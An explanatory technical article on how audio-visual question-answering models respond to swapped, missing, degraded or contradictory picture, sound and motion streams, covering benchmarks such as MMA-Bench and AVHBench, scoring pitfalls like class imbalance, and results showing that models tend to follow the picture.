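# Conflicting audio, video and sensor inputs in question-answering models, and fine-tuning on perturbed inputs as a remedy

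## What is a conflict between modalities, and what would a correct answer be?

Audio-visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about a video clip using its picture and sound. Most current systems for this task are audio-visual language models, which are language models like those behind chatbots that also receive video and audio. Some research systems also take input from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a worn or built-in sensor that records acceleration and rotation. Picture, sound, motion data and text are modalities. A stream is the input from one modality in a particular recording, such as the soundtrack of a clip.

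Developers train most of these models on recordings whose streams agree. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the streams disagree, using a set of clips they built called MMA-Bench. In one clip, a church bell swings in its tower while a dog barks on the soundtrack. The researchers started with an aligned clip, in which the bell was both seen and heard, and replaced its audio with audio from an unrelated clip. This soundtrack swap produces a misaligned clip. They then asked each model two questions, one about the class of thing visible in the video and one about the class of sound. The correct answers for this clip are "church bell" and "dog". The stream that a question asks about is the queried stream, and the other, which here points to a different answer, is the distractor stream.

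### From recording to answer

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the model that Chen and colleagues later retrained. The model first converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder, a neural network already trained on sound, condenses this grid into vectors (lists of numbers) that each cover about 40 milliseconds, so ten seconds of barking become roughly 250 vectors. A vision encoder with about 675 million parameters cuts the video frames into patches 14 pixels square, and a small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. A frame of 504 by 504 pixels, the size Chen and colleagues used in training, has 1,296 patches and becomes 324 vectors.

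Connecting layers, usually called projections, map these vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The vectors then serve as tokens, like the words and word fragments of the question. Qwen2.5-Omni arranges them in two-second blocks, with each block's visual tokens before its audio tokens, and gives every token a time position in steps of 40 milliseconds. The bell and the bark, both at the fourth second, therefore have the same time position.

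The language model processes this sequence in layers, using attention to let tokens influence one another. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. The matrix formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The word "sound" in the question may draw heavily on the audio tokens and lightly on the visual ones, or the reverse. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

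Evidence for "church bell" and evidence for "dog" are therefore in the same sequence, and no dedicated step checks whether they belong together. According to *CAD* (2026), the shared timeline makes it possible to reason jointly over picture and sound, but inconsistent signals may lead to harmful conflicts when the model fuses them. The newer model in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) keeps the single sequence and mainly changes how it marks time, because the earlier position numbers became too sparse in long videos. *RAVEN* (Biswas, Khan and Islam, 2025) extends the same arrangement to motion data with a third encoder for the IMU.

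A trained model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, with an optimiser adjusting the weights to make the tokens of each correct answer more probable. Perturbation-aware fine-tuning includes examples with input streams that the trainers have deliberately disturbed. Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes less because it freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, so that an input x produces W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r very small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the optimiser trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the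 unaltered model, and developers can later add BA to W₀ so that the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original. Training leaves W₀ unchanged, but the combined model may still behave differently on any input, including inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning set. Chen and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues both use LoRA.

### Five disturbances

The bell clip can go wrong in ways other than a swapped soundtrack. The simplest is a missing stream, which happens when someone covers the lens, the microphone is off or a motion sensor drops data packets. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) defines the case for models that had every stream in training but lack one in use, and names three ways to fill the gap: a masking token, a stream of zeros, or a learned placeholder. Chen and colleagues use black frames and silence. These substitutes are not quite equivalent, since a silent soundtrack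 is still an input and may be accurate. Silence alone could mean either that the microphone failed or that the bell was hanging still.

A degraded stream still carries some of its evidence. Wind across the microphone may partly mask the bell's ringing, and motion data are often noisy even when the sensor works as intended. The difference between a degraded stream and a missing one is a matter of degree. Once there is so much noise that no listener could identify the bell, the sound is absent for the purposes of the question, even though there is an audio file.

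Contradiction between streams is harder to define. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) defines conflict between picture and text as an inequality of information, Info(V) ≠ Info(T), and divides it into conflicts over objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. Applied unchanged to picture and sound, this definition would cover almost every recording, because the two nearly always carry different information. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) separates objects that are both visible and audible from those that are visible but silent and those that are audible but out of view. If a dog barks behind the camera while a bell hangs still in front of it, the picture and the sound are both accurate even though they have nothing in common.

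Two streams contradict each other only if they support answers to the same question that cannot both be right. The bell-and-dog clip meets this condition if the question is what single event the clip records, but not if the question is only what can be seen. Nothing in the file shows whether the dog was behind the camera or its sound came from another clip. The same difficulty arises in ordinary recordings with off-camera speech, dubbed dialogue or music laid over footage. Motion data can also conflict with video. For example, a faulty wrist sensor may indicate that the bell-ringer's arm is at rest while the picture shows the ringer pulling the rope.

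Streams can also agree in content but be out of sync. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so a bell filmed from 700 metres away is heard about two seconds after it visibly strikes. Unsynchronised equipment has the same effect, and Biswas and colleagues note that sensor data often arrive asynchronously. Such a delay doesn't prevent a model from identifying the bell, but it makes any answer about order or cause unreliable. *AVTrustBench* (Chowdhury, Nag and colleagues, 2025) creates a stronger mismatch by swapping the order of two sound events without changing the video.

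*Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three alignment configurations of VideoLLaMA 2 on whether picture and sound match. All three stayed near chance. Stronger temporal alignment changed the model's bias towards one answer or the other but did not make it better at resolving conflicts in content.

The fifth disturbance leaves the recording intact and puts the error in the text. Chen and colleagues place a false caption before the question, such as one describing a vehicle. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the error in the question itself, for example by changing a man's maroon polo shirt to a blue one. In the bell example, a question could ask how often the bell swings after the cat leaves the tower, although there is no cat.

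### Four kinds of correct answer

The correct answer depends on what the person asking needs, so identifying the disturbance is not enough to determine it. A service that describes sounds to deaf viewers should answer from the stream the question asks about. For the bell-and-dog clip, it should answer "dog" when asked about the sound, for which the picture is at best irrelevant, and "church bell" when asked about the picture. Chen and colleagues apply this standard in MMA-Bench.

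Other tasks treat the disturbance as damage and look for what the undisturbed recording showed. The correct answer to the question about the sound is then "church bell", since that is what the clip contained before the swap. The standard looks odd for a soundtrack that someone has replaced entirely, and sensible for noise or lost data. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a camera wearer who trips while something blocks the lens: the jolt in the motion data and the thud in the audio are the only informative signals, and a useful system would report the fall. (Whether trainers should keep the original label on a disturbed training example is a separate decision.)

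*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) sets a related task in which a narrator confidently attributes an event to a cause that does not appear in the video, while the real cause is clearly visible. In the bell example, the narrator might say that an electric motor is ringing the bell while the video shows the ringer pulling the rope. The question is about the event itself, not about what either stream contains, so the model has to work out which stream is reliable before it can answer. Answering from the sound, which was correct in the deaf viewer's case, would be wrong here.

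Someone who checks footage for manipulation instead needs the model to report the mismatch. Kim and colleagues pose this as a yes-or-no question, "Are the context of video and audio matching?", and for the bell-and-dog clip the correct answer is "no". Naming the dog or the bell would not count, even if accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues expect the model to point out a mismatch without being asked so directly. In one of their examples, the video shows a fire engine while the audio contains waves and gulls, and the model should object to the combination even though some of the answer options are tempting.

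Finally, a model may have to abstain, or decline to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) separates questions that the evidence can settle from those it cannot, because the necessary information is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope. Abstention is correct for the second group, which includes questions with several equally defensible answers. For the bell-and-dog clip, a model should abstain when asked "Which one event does this clip record?" but should answer "What sound does it contain?" because the barking is audible. If silence replaces the barking, there is no sound to classify, so a multiple-choice test needs an option such as "None of the above".

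*Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses abstention in a wider sense: the model should withhold any answer that is likely to be wrong, for whatever reason. A selector releases an answer only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The two senses of abstention can differ on whether the model should answer. For example, a model that infers ringing from the sight of a bell may produce a high confidence score with no audio evidence, and may even be right about the original recording.

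### Why success at one does not imply success at another

When asked about the sound in the bell-and-dog clip, a model should say "dog" if the standard is to answer from the queried stream and "church bell" if it is to recover the original recording, so it can't meet both. Recovery and abstention also conflict when the soundtrack is silent. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni, before any retraining, still named the original class of sound for 54.39% of silenced clips, compared with 46.60% with the soundtrack in place. That is a fair result, and even an improvement, if the goal is recovery, but if the model should abstain, every one of those answers is an error because it had no sound to go on.

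Reporting a mismatch takes a different ability from choosing which stream to answer from. A model can answer "dog" from the sound alone, but it has to compare the sound with the picture to report that they don't match. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on swapped soundtracks, its accuracy on the sound question for misaligned clips rose from 25.16% to 79.79%. On the matching task of Kim and colleagues, it scored 49.57% both before and after the fine-tuning. Half of the pairs in that task match, so the retrained model did no better than guessing, even though its new skill might seem to require the ability to detect a mismatch.

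A model that answers most questions correctly may still be poor at identifying which of its answers to withhold. Tran and colleagues examined QA-TIGER, a specialised system that answers more than 77% of questions correctly on MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances. To keep the error rate among its answers to 1%, it could answer only about 14% of the questions. Too many of its wrong answers had confidence scores similar to those of its right answers for a threshold to separate them.

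Nguyen and colleagues found that a model can answer ordinary questions well but miss false premises, or the reverse. OmniVinci, an openly available model, answered 75.4% of ordinary visual questions correctly but caught 6.6% of false visual premises. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary Google model, caught 94.0% of the false premises but answered only 50.2% of the ordinary questions correctly, because it too often chose options that rejected a true premise.

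## How are conflicts staged and scored, and when does a score mislead?

Ordinary recordings are a poor test of conflict because their picture and sound usually come from the same event. A model that ignores the soundtrack and guesses "ringing" when it sees a bell will be right most of the time. Researchers therefore create conflicts, usually by editing clips, and then choose a score that reflects the kind of answer they want. Both the way they create the conflicts and the score they choose can make a model look better or worse than it is.

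### Staging a conflict

Designers usually stage a conflict by swapping the soundtrack, as when the sound of a barking dog was put behind the picture of the church bell. Because they know what each stream contains, every question has a correct answer and a predictable wrong one. Chowdhury and colleagues swap the picture instead. They keep the sound of a man playing a guitar and a question about it, but show a man unboxing a parcel.

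Muting the sound or blanking the picture removes evidence without adding a contradiction. These edits test whether a model invents what it can't perceive, and they also serve as controls. If a model gives the same wrong answer about the picture with the sound muted, the sound did not cause the error.

When a dog's bark is laid over the ringing bell, both sounds are in the clip, so "What sound does the clip contain?" has two correct answers, and the model's answer may depend on loudness. The designer has to fix the relative volume and ask a more specific question, such as which sound is louder. To test the effect of a false caption, the designer can ask about the same clip with and without the caption and compare the answers.

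Some recordings contain a conflict without any editing, such as a street scene in which an ambulance siren sounds out of view while the visible cars are silent. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* that such clips are rare and hard to collect in large numbers, so they too use swaps.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy on the queried stream is the share of questions for which the model correctly reports what that stream contains. Low accuracy can mean that the other stream misled the model or that the model is bad at recognising sounds. The drop in accuracy from aligned to misaligned clips helps to separate these two problems. On the sound questions of Chen and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni before retraining dropped by about 21 percentage points, but more than half of its answers were already wrong on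 aligned clips.

A small drop can also mean that the model ignores the recording altogether, because such a model gives the same answers before and after a swap.

The share of answers that name the distractor's content gives more detail about the errors. Suppose two models both answer 25% of sound questions correctly on misaligned clips. If one gives the visible object's sound in 70% of its answers and the other does so in 10%, the first is answering from the picture and the second mostly can't identify the sound, so they would need different remedies. This score requires questions with more than two possible answers, because a yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer.

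The abstention rate is the share of questions that the model declines to answer. It has to be reported separately for questions that the evidence can settle and questions that it can't, because a model that always declines gets a perfect score on the unanswerable questions without answering any of the answerable ones.

For yes-or-no questions, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the mix of questions.

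### AVHBench

Kim and colleagues built AVHBench from 2,136 clips, of which 1,106 are unedited and 1,030 have a soundtrack from another video. The benchmark has 1,106 captions and 5,302 question-answer pairs, half answered "yes" and half "no". To write the questions, the researchers gave GPT-4 existing captions and the output of an image-tagging model. GPT-4 sorted the contents of each clip by whether they could be seen, heard or both, and fixed rules turned these lists into questions. Human annotators corrected the results after each stage.

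There are four tasks. In the first, the model answers 1,136 questions about whether something audible is also visible. In the second, it answers 2,290 questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, and in the third, 1,876 questions about whether picture and sound match. In the fourth, it describes what it sees and hears. One clip shows a black dog playing with a duck on a lawn while birds chirp out of view. The correct answer is "no" to both "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" and "Is the chirping bird visible in the video?"

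In the second task, the object is in the picture whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". A model that relies on the picture will therefore always answer "yes" and score 50%, the same as a model that answers "yes" regardless of the input. Video-LLaMA, an early audio-visual language model, answered "yes" to nearly every question in the first three tasks, and its accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.2%. Its F1 score, a common alternative to accuracy, was about 0.67, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. F1 combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true "yes" cases the model finds) as 2PR/(P + R). Always answering "yes" gives P = 0.5 and R = 1, so it earns an F1 of 0.67, which can be mistaken for skill.

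Kim and colleagues' single-stream runs help show whether a model answers "yes" out of a general tendency or because the other stream distracts it. With the soundtrack removed, Video-LLaMA still answered "yes" to every question about what was visible, so the sound can't have caused those answers. On questions about the sound, removing the picture reduced its "yes" answers to 86.2% and raised its accuracy from 50.2% to 58.4%. The picture therefore seems to have had some influence on those answers, in addition to the model's strong tendency to answer "yes".

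### AVTrustBench

AVTrustBench, by Chowdhury and colleagues, is much larger, with about 600,000 multiple-choice items in nine tasks, divided into three groups. The first group, with about 350,000 items, contains mismatched clips like the guitar example and questions with faulty answer options. In some of these questions the options are plausible but all wrong, and in others they have nothing to do with the clip.

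The second group tests composition: whether a model keeps track of which event came first and which property belongs to which event. In one clip a goat bleats and a rooster screams, and the answer options contain the same words in different orders, so recognising the two animals is not enough. The group includes clips with reordered sounds, and pairs of clips joined end to end with questions about the order of events.

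The third group measures dependence on one modality, using only questions that need both audio and video. For example, answering "Is the violin on the right louder than the drum in the middle?" requires video to locate the instruments and audio to compare their loudness. The researchers remove the audio or the video and test whether the model detects that it is missing.

AVHBench's fixed questions make it easy to see which stream misled a model, but random guessing gets half of them right. AVTrustBench covers more kinds of fault, including some in which the recording is consistent and only the answer options are wrong, so a single average over all nine tasks would be a poor measure of how a model handles conflict between picture and sound.

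### A test where "no" is nearly always right

AVHBench has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, but a subset of it may not. Sudheer and colleagues filtered existing test material for severe contradictions and obtained 1,281 items, 92% of which had the answer "no". Such filtering tends to produce this imbalance because the right answer to whether a contradictory picture and soundtrack match is "no".

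The researchers recognised the problem and compared their three versions of VideoLLaMA 2 on the full benchmark instead. The first version places the audio tokens after the visual ones. The last interleaves the two by time and was trained with one stream hidden at random. Their figures show how much the imbalance could have distorted the scores. The right-hand column of the table is calculated on the assumption that each version would be right equally often on "yes" and "no" items in the filtered set.

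| Model | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Score on a balanced set | Score on a set with 92% "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 92% |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| VideoLLaMA 2, first version | 55.5% | 44.1% | 49.8% | 45.0% |
| VideoLLaMA 2, last version | 35.1% | 65.2% | 50.2% | 62.8% |

The extra training would have appeared to add almost 18 points on the filtered set, but it added just 0.4 on the balanced set because only the bias had changed.

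The same imbalance weakens another of the paper's results. InternVideo2, a video model tested without retraining, scored 60.1% on the full benchmark and 27.8% on the filtered set. Sudheer and colleagues conclude that conflict actively misleads the model, since it did far worse than a coin toss. But a model that said "yes" 76% of the time without looking or listening would also score about 28% on that set. InternVideo2 said "yes" only 49% of the time on the full benchmark, so it would have had to say "yes" more often on the filtered items, and the picture may well be the reason. Accuracy alone can't establish this. The paper also reports the model's score on the full benchmark inconsistently, as 52.3% in one place and 60.1% in another.

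### Distractors that barely distract

A clip's audio and video can conflict without affecting the model's answers. Selvakumar and colleagues checked the AVHBench questions that ask whether a visible object is making a sound. Accuracy was 75.6% with both audio and video and 73.0% with the video removed. Removing misleading video should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A score of 75.6% on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can answer correctly despite misleading video.

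By contrast, all six of the older models in the original AVHBench experiments did better on these questions without the video, by margins from 0.8 points for ImageBind-LLM to almost 20 for ChatBridge. A distractor's strength therefore depends on the model as well as the clip, so the check has to be repeated for each model.

To get stronger conflicts, Selvakumar and colleagues swapped soundtracks based on dissimilarity rather than at random. They turned the captions for each soundtrack and picture into vectors and measured the similarity of every possible pair. A matching algorithm then assigned one soundtrack to each picture so that the total similarity was as low as possible, and the team kept 250 of the least similar pairs. In one pair, the picture shows a black bird on a wire with its beak open as if singing, while the soundtrack is of a man talking over running water and tapping noises.

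This method avoids a weakness of random swaps, which can pair two clips that both contain, say, a man talking, and so produce no conflict. It doesn't guarantee a tempting distractor, though. A still landscape may have nothing in common with the sound of a drill, but unlike the open beak, it doesn't suggest any particular wrong sound. Low similarity between captions can't distinguish the two cases.

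### Answering without the recording

A model may also score well without using the audio or the video. MUSIC-AVQA's 9,129 test questions about music come from 33 templates. *Look, Listen, and Answer* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result in which STG, a model specialised for this task, answered 54.09% correctly when given only the question. There are 42 possible answers, so picking one at random would be right about 2% of the time. STG probably learned regularities such as "yes" being the usual answer to questions that begin with "Is" and contain "playing".

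STG scored 71.52% with the recording and three-quarters of that without it. This doesn't prove that it ignores the recording when it has one. But such a model could look robust in a conflict test simply because swapping the soundtrack doesn't change answers that never depended on the sound.

Ma and colleagues responded with MUSIC-AVQA-R, which keeps the original training questions, including their biases, and changes only the test questions. They used a paraphrasing tool to produce 25 new versions of each test question and kept those that at least two of three annotators approved. The resulting set has 211,572 questions and a vocabulary of 465 words, up from 93. STG's accuracy fell to 52.80%. The underlying questions and recordings are the same, so most of this drop must come from the new wording. This shows that STG depends on familiar phrases, although a small model trained on 93 words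 may also misinterpret some of the new words.

The second change was to report frequent and rare answers separately. The researchers grouped the questions by type and measured how evenly the answers in each group were spread with the normalised entropy −Σ p log p / log N, where p is the share of each answer and N is the number of different answers. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common. They kept only the groups that scored below 0.9 and counted an answer as rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. On counting questions about the picture, STG was right 59.86% of the time when the answer was frequent and 12.94% when it was rare, as one would expect from a model that has learned which numbers are common. But on audio-visual questions about whether something exists, STG did slightly better on the rare answers.

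With the fixed multiplier, every answer in a group can count as rare. If a group has 55 "yes" and 45 "no" answers, the average is 50 and the threshold 60, so neither answer reaches it. *FortisAVQA and MAVEN* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rephrased questions but replaces this rule with one that adapts to each group. The new rule counts the most common answers as frequent and the rest as rare. The frequent answers make up a fraction k of the different answers, where k is the smallest fraction that lets them cover at least 1 − k of the questions. If there are ten possible answers and the top two account for 80% of the questions, k is 0.2 and those two are frequent. In the yes-or-no group, "yes" becomes frequent and "no" rare. Over the whole set, this gives 142,548 questions with frequent answers and 69,024 with rare ones.

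Testing a large model on all of these is expensive, so the researchers also offer a 1% sample of 2,123 questions. Some of its categories are very small. It has only 41 audio-visual counting questions with rare answers, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 15 points.

The same paper illustrates how much familiarity with a dataset can raise a score. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no training on MUSIC-AVQA, scored 54.06% on a 10% sample of the original questions. STG scored almost exactly the same with neither picture nor sound. A ranking by accuracy would put the two level, although STG had learned the dataset's patterns while GPT-4o was working from evidence.

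Neither new test set alters a recording. They can reveal that a model relies on the wording of a question or on common answers, but a model that passes might still answer from the picture when asked about the sound.

### Forced choices and automatic graders

Fixed answer options make scoring easy but restrict what a model can express. A model asked whether the bell is ringing in a clip with barking on the soundtrack can only answer "no" and can't add that the sound seems to come from somewhere else. The options also affect the difficulty. In AVTrustBench, on questions about whether something is present, GPT-4o recognised that no option was correct in 50.97% of cases when the options were irrelevant to the clip, and in 36.28% when they were plausible. In these runs, the prompt included an instruction to answer "None of the above" if the correct answer was missing. Without that instruction,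 Chowdhury and colleagues also accept replies that the choices are irrelevant or that the video and the question don't match.

Replies that don't fit the required format also make scores harder to interpret. In AVHBench's matching task, ChatBridge said "yes" to 13.0% of the questions and scored 29.9%. If it had said "no" to all the others, it would have scored at least 37%, even if every "yes" was wrong. Unless the figures contain an error, some of its replies must have been neither "yes" nor "no", and its low score is partly due to not answering in the required form.

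Sudheer and colleagues count only replies that are exactly "yes" or "no". They report that InternVideo2 broke this format in 1,108 of 6,408 cases (17.3%), and they attribute this to conflict between the streams. Nearly all of those cases were probably captions, for which "yes" or "no" would have been the wrong response. The total of 6,408 is the sum of AVHBench's 5,302 yes-or-no questions and its 1,106 captions, and the paper's results table contains exactly 5,302 scored replies from InternVideo2.

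Selvakumar and colleagues ask the model for a free description rather than offering fixed options, because a model can often pick the right option by superficial pattern matching. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the description with reference captions and scores it from 0 to 1 separately for sound and picture. Two graduate students scored 200 descriptions to check Qwen3-32B's scoring. The rank correlation between their scores and Qwen3-32B's was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for picture, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

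That is good agreement about which descriptions are better, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the marks are too high or too low. A grader that always gave half the human mark would have a correlation of 1. Like the grader, the students worked only from the written captions, so neither could detect a sound that the reference caption had left out. The mark also combines missed sounds with invented ones. One of the worked examples in the grader's instructions gives 0.25 to a description that gets the drilling right, misses the music and a man's voice, and invents birdsong, rustling and a sigh. To learn whether the invented sounds came from the picture, someone would have to count them separately.

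Older automatic measures, which compare the wording of a description with a reference, are not clearly more reliable. In Kim and colleagues' captioning task, Video-LLaMA ranked first of six models on one such measure, METEOR, but fifth on a measure that uses GPT-4 to judge accuracy.

### Random swaps and deliberate attacks

Chowdhury and colleagues call their first group of tasks "Adversarial attack", and Sudheer and colleagues describe their filtered set as adversarial. However, both teams chose their items without searching for inputs that would defeat a particular model, as did Selvakumar and colleagues when they selected dissimilar pairs. These tests all estimate how often a model fails on a certain kind of conflict, which is the right measure for accidents such as a mislabelled file or a faulty microphone.

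An attacker can keep trying soundtracks until one works. Suppose an unrelated soundtrack has a 5% chance of making a model misreport what a clip shows. A test that swaps soundtracks at random would measure 95% accuracy. But an attacker who tries 50 soundtracks on the same clip has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, if the chances are independent. An attacker with access to the model's weights could also compute small changes to the sound.

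Some datasets for other kinds of question answering come closer to this situation. Ma and colleagues describe how human annotators write questions against a trained model, and the designers keep only those it gets wrong. Such a set is harder than a random one, but it targets that model's weaknesses, so a different model may score higher on it for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

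## Which stream do models follow when picture and sound disagree?

When a clip's picture and sound disagree, most audio-visual language models tend to follow the picture, even if the question is about the sound. Researchers call this visual dominance. MMA-Bench, the test with the church bell and the barking dog, measures it most directly. Its results also suggest that models are poor at recognising sounds, which would cause some of the same errors. Other tests have found models that follow the soundtrack instead.

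### Building MMA-Bench

Chen and colleagues started with the 20,371 clips in the evaluation part of AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, typically ten seconds long, with labels for 527 kinds of sound. They merged or dropped classes that were too narrow, ambiguous or unconnected to a visible action. For example, an alarm may ring with no alarm in view, labels such as "whimper" and "baby cry" overlap, and a clip labelled "violin" may contain other instruments. This left 3,518 clips.

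Qwen2.5-Omni-7B then screened these clips by answering four yes-or-no questions about each. Two were about whether the labelled thing was clearly visible, once with the sound removed and once with it on. The other two were about whether its sound was clearly audible, once with a black screen and once with the picture. Two human annotators reviewed the 1,102 clips that passed all four and kept a clip only if both agreed that the source of the sound was the main thing in the frame, that its sound was dominant and that the video showed the action producing it. This left 658 aligned clips in 49 classes. Each has one misaligned counterpart with a soundtrack taken at random from a different class, so the benchmark has 1,316 clips.

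The model answers both of the benchmark's questions by picking from a list of 49 classes, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The two questions have the same answer on an aligned clip, so only the misaligned clips show whether a model uses the soundtrack to answer the question about sound.

The benchmark contains only clips whose sound Qwen2.5-Omni had already confirmed as audible, and annotators rejected 444 of the 1,102 clips that the model had passed. This screening may favour Qwen2.5-Omni, so small differences between its scores and those of other models mean little. Even so, it chose the right class of sound for fewer than half of the aligned clips. Confirming that a dog is audible is evidently much easier than picking "dog" from a long list.

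### Scores before and after the swap

Chen and colleagues tested eight models without any retraining on swapped clips. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Sound question, aligned | Sound question, misaligned | Picture question, aligned | Picture question, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.37 | 24.95 | 97.90 | 95.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.21 | 9.42 | 96.71 | 91.91 |
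| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 59.19 | 4.04 | 94.89 | 94.11 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 57.39 | 14.58 | 92.88 | 83.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.60 | 25.16 | 76.68 | 58.72 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 36.12 | 18.46 | 56.35 | 36.11 |
| ChatBridge | 41.61 | 7.07 | 51.64 | 54.71 |
| PandaGPT | 13.12 | 1.18 | 28.75 | 29.79 |

The swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than 3 points on picture questions but by 35 on sound questions. Qwen3-Omni-30B's scores fell by 9 and 43 points, respectively. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite lost less than one point on picture questions and 55 on sound questions, and its final score of 4.04% was close to random guessing.

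A larger model was not necessarily more robust. Qwen3-Omni has about four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Omni and did better on both questions for aligned clips, but identified fewer of the swapped sounds. This may be because a model that recognises pictures more reliably is also more distracted by them.

VideoLLaMA 2 and Qwen2.5-Omni fit this pattern less well. VideoLLaMA 2 lost 20 points on picture questions and 18 on sound questions, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost 18 and 21, respectively. In both models, the wrong soundtrack disrupted answers about the picture about as much as the wrong picture disrupted answers about the sound. Their errors seem to come more from a failure to ignore the distractor stream, whether picture or sound, than from a fixed bias toward the picture.

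Qwen3-Omni failed to identify 85% of the swapped sounds. It is unclear how many of these errors the picture caused, because the accuracy scores don't show how often the model named the visible object instead.

### Better without the sound

Chen and colleagues also replaced the soundtracks of the aligned clips with silence but still asked about the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 60.37% to 95.55%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 57.21% to 91.79%. The scoring still counted the original class as correct, and the model had to choose an answer from the list. A model that recognises a dog in the picture and associates dogs with barking will choose "dog". Gemini 2.5 Pro recognises about 98% of the pictures, so it can answer nearly all of these questions correctly without sound.

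That accounts for the 95.55% but not for the much lower score with the sound on, when the same picture pointed to the same correct answer. In at least 35% of the clips, adding the genuine soundtrack must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model that simply followed the picture would have scored about 95% with the sound on as well, so Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently uses the soundtrack when there is one, and it often misidentifies the sounds in it. This counts against Chen and colleagues' view that the higher score in silence is a sign that visual expectations drive the model's decisions.

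A model may answer a question about a silent soundtrack only because it has no other option. The researchers therefore added "None of the above" to the list and removed the stream that the question was about, so that abstaining was the only correct answer. With the sound removed, the models usually named a sound that wasn't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 3.79% of the sound questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1.06%, Qwen3-Omni on 11.71% and Qwen2.5-Omni on 9.86%.

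When the frames were black and the question was about the picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 47.42% of the time, over twelve times as often as when the audio was silent. This is a clear sign of visual dominance, because the model fills in missing sound from the picture far more readily than it fills in a missing picture from the sound. The other three models rarely abstained in either case. With black frames, Qwen3-Omni abstained 15.05% of the time, Qwen2.5-Omni 10.94% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.04%. These models seem to tend to answer rather than abstain, in addition to any preference for one stream.

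ChatBridge, one of the weaker models on ordinary questions, had the highest abstention rates, at 55.77% for black frames and 37.69% for silence. It may be better at detecting an empty stream, or it may choose "None of the above" often regardless of the input. Its abstention rate on intact clips would distinguish these explanations, but the published results don't include it.

### A cello that can be seen but not heard

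In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduce AV-ConfuseBench, a benchmark that includes 39 videos of several instruments playing together. They muted one instrument in each video and left the rest audible, which makes the missing sound harder to detect than complete silence. The model was then asked 73 questions about whether the muted instrument could be heard, with a warning in the prompt that the audio was corrupted and that some instrument was muted.

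The correct answer was always "no". Video-LLaMA2-7B gave it for 2 of the 73 questions, Baichuan-Omni-7B for 4, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for 7, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 21 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 50. (The paper's text gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher error rate, 38.36%, than the 31.50% in its results table.)

A habit of saying "yes" could therefore also explain the low scores. The test can't rule this out because it has no questions about the instruments that are still playing. For Qwen2.5-Omni, however, results on AVHBench show that a blanket habit of saying "yes" can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy at 71.67% on the AVHBench questions about whether a visible object is making a sound, where about half of the correct answers are "no". Even if the model got every "yes" question right, it must have correctly said "no" to at least 43% of the others, compared with 10% in AV-ConfuseBench.

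The musical setting probably matters too. When a cello falls silent in an ensemble, the violins continue, and a model has to separate similar sounds to detect that the cello is missing. A model that wrongly answers "yes" could be relying on the sight of the cellist bowing, or it could be unable to tell a cello from a viola.

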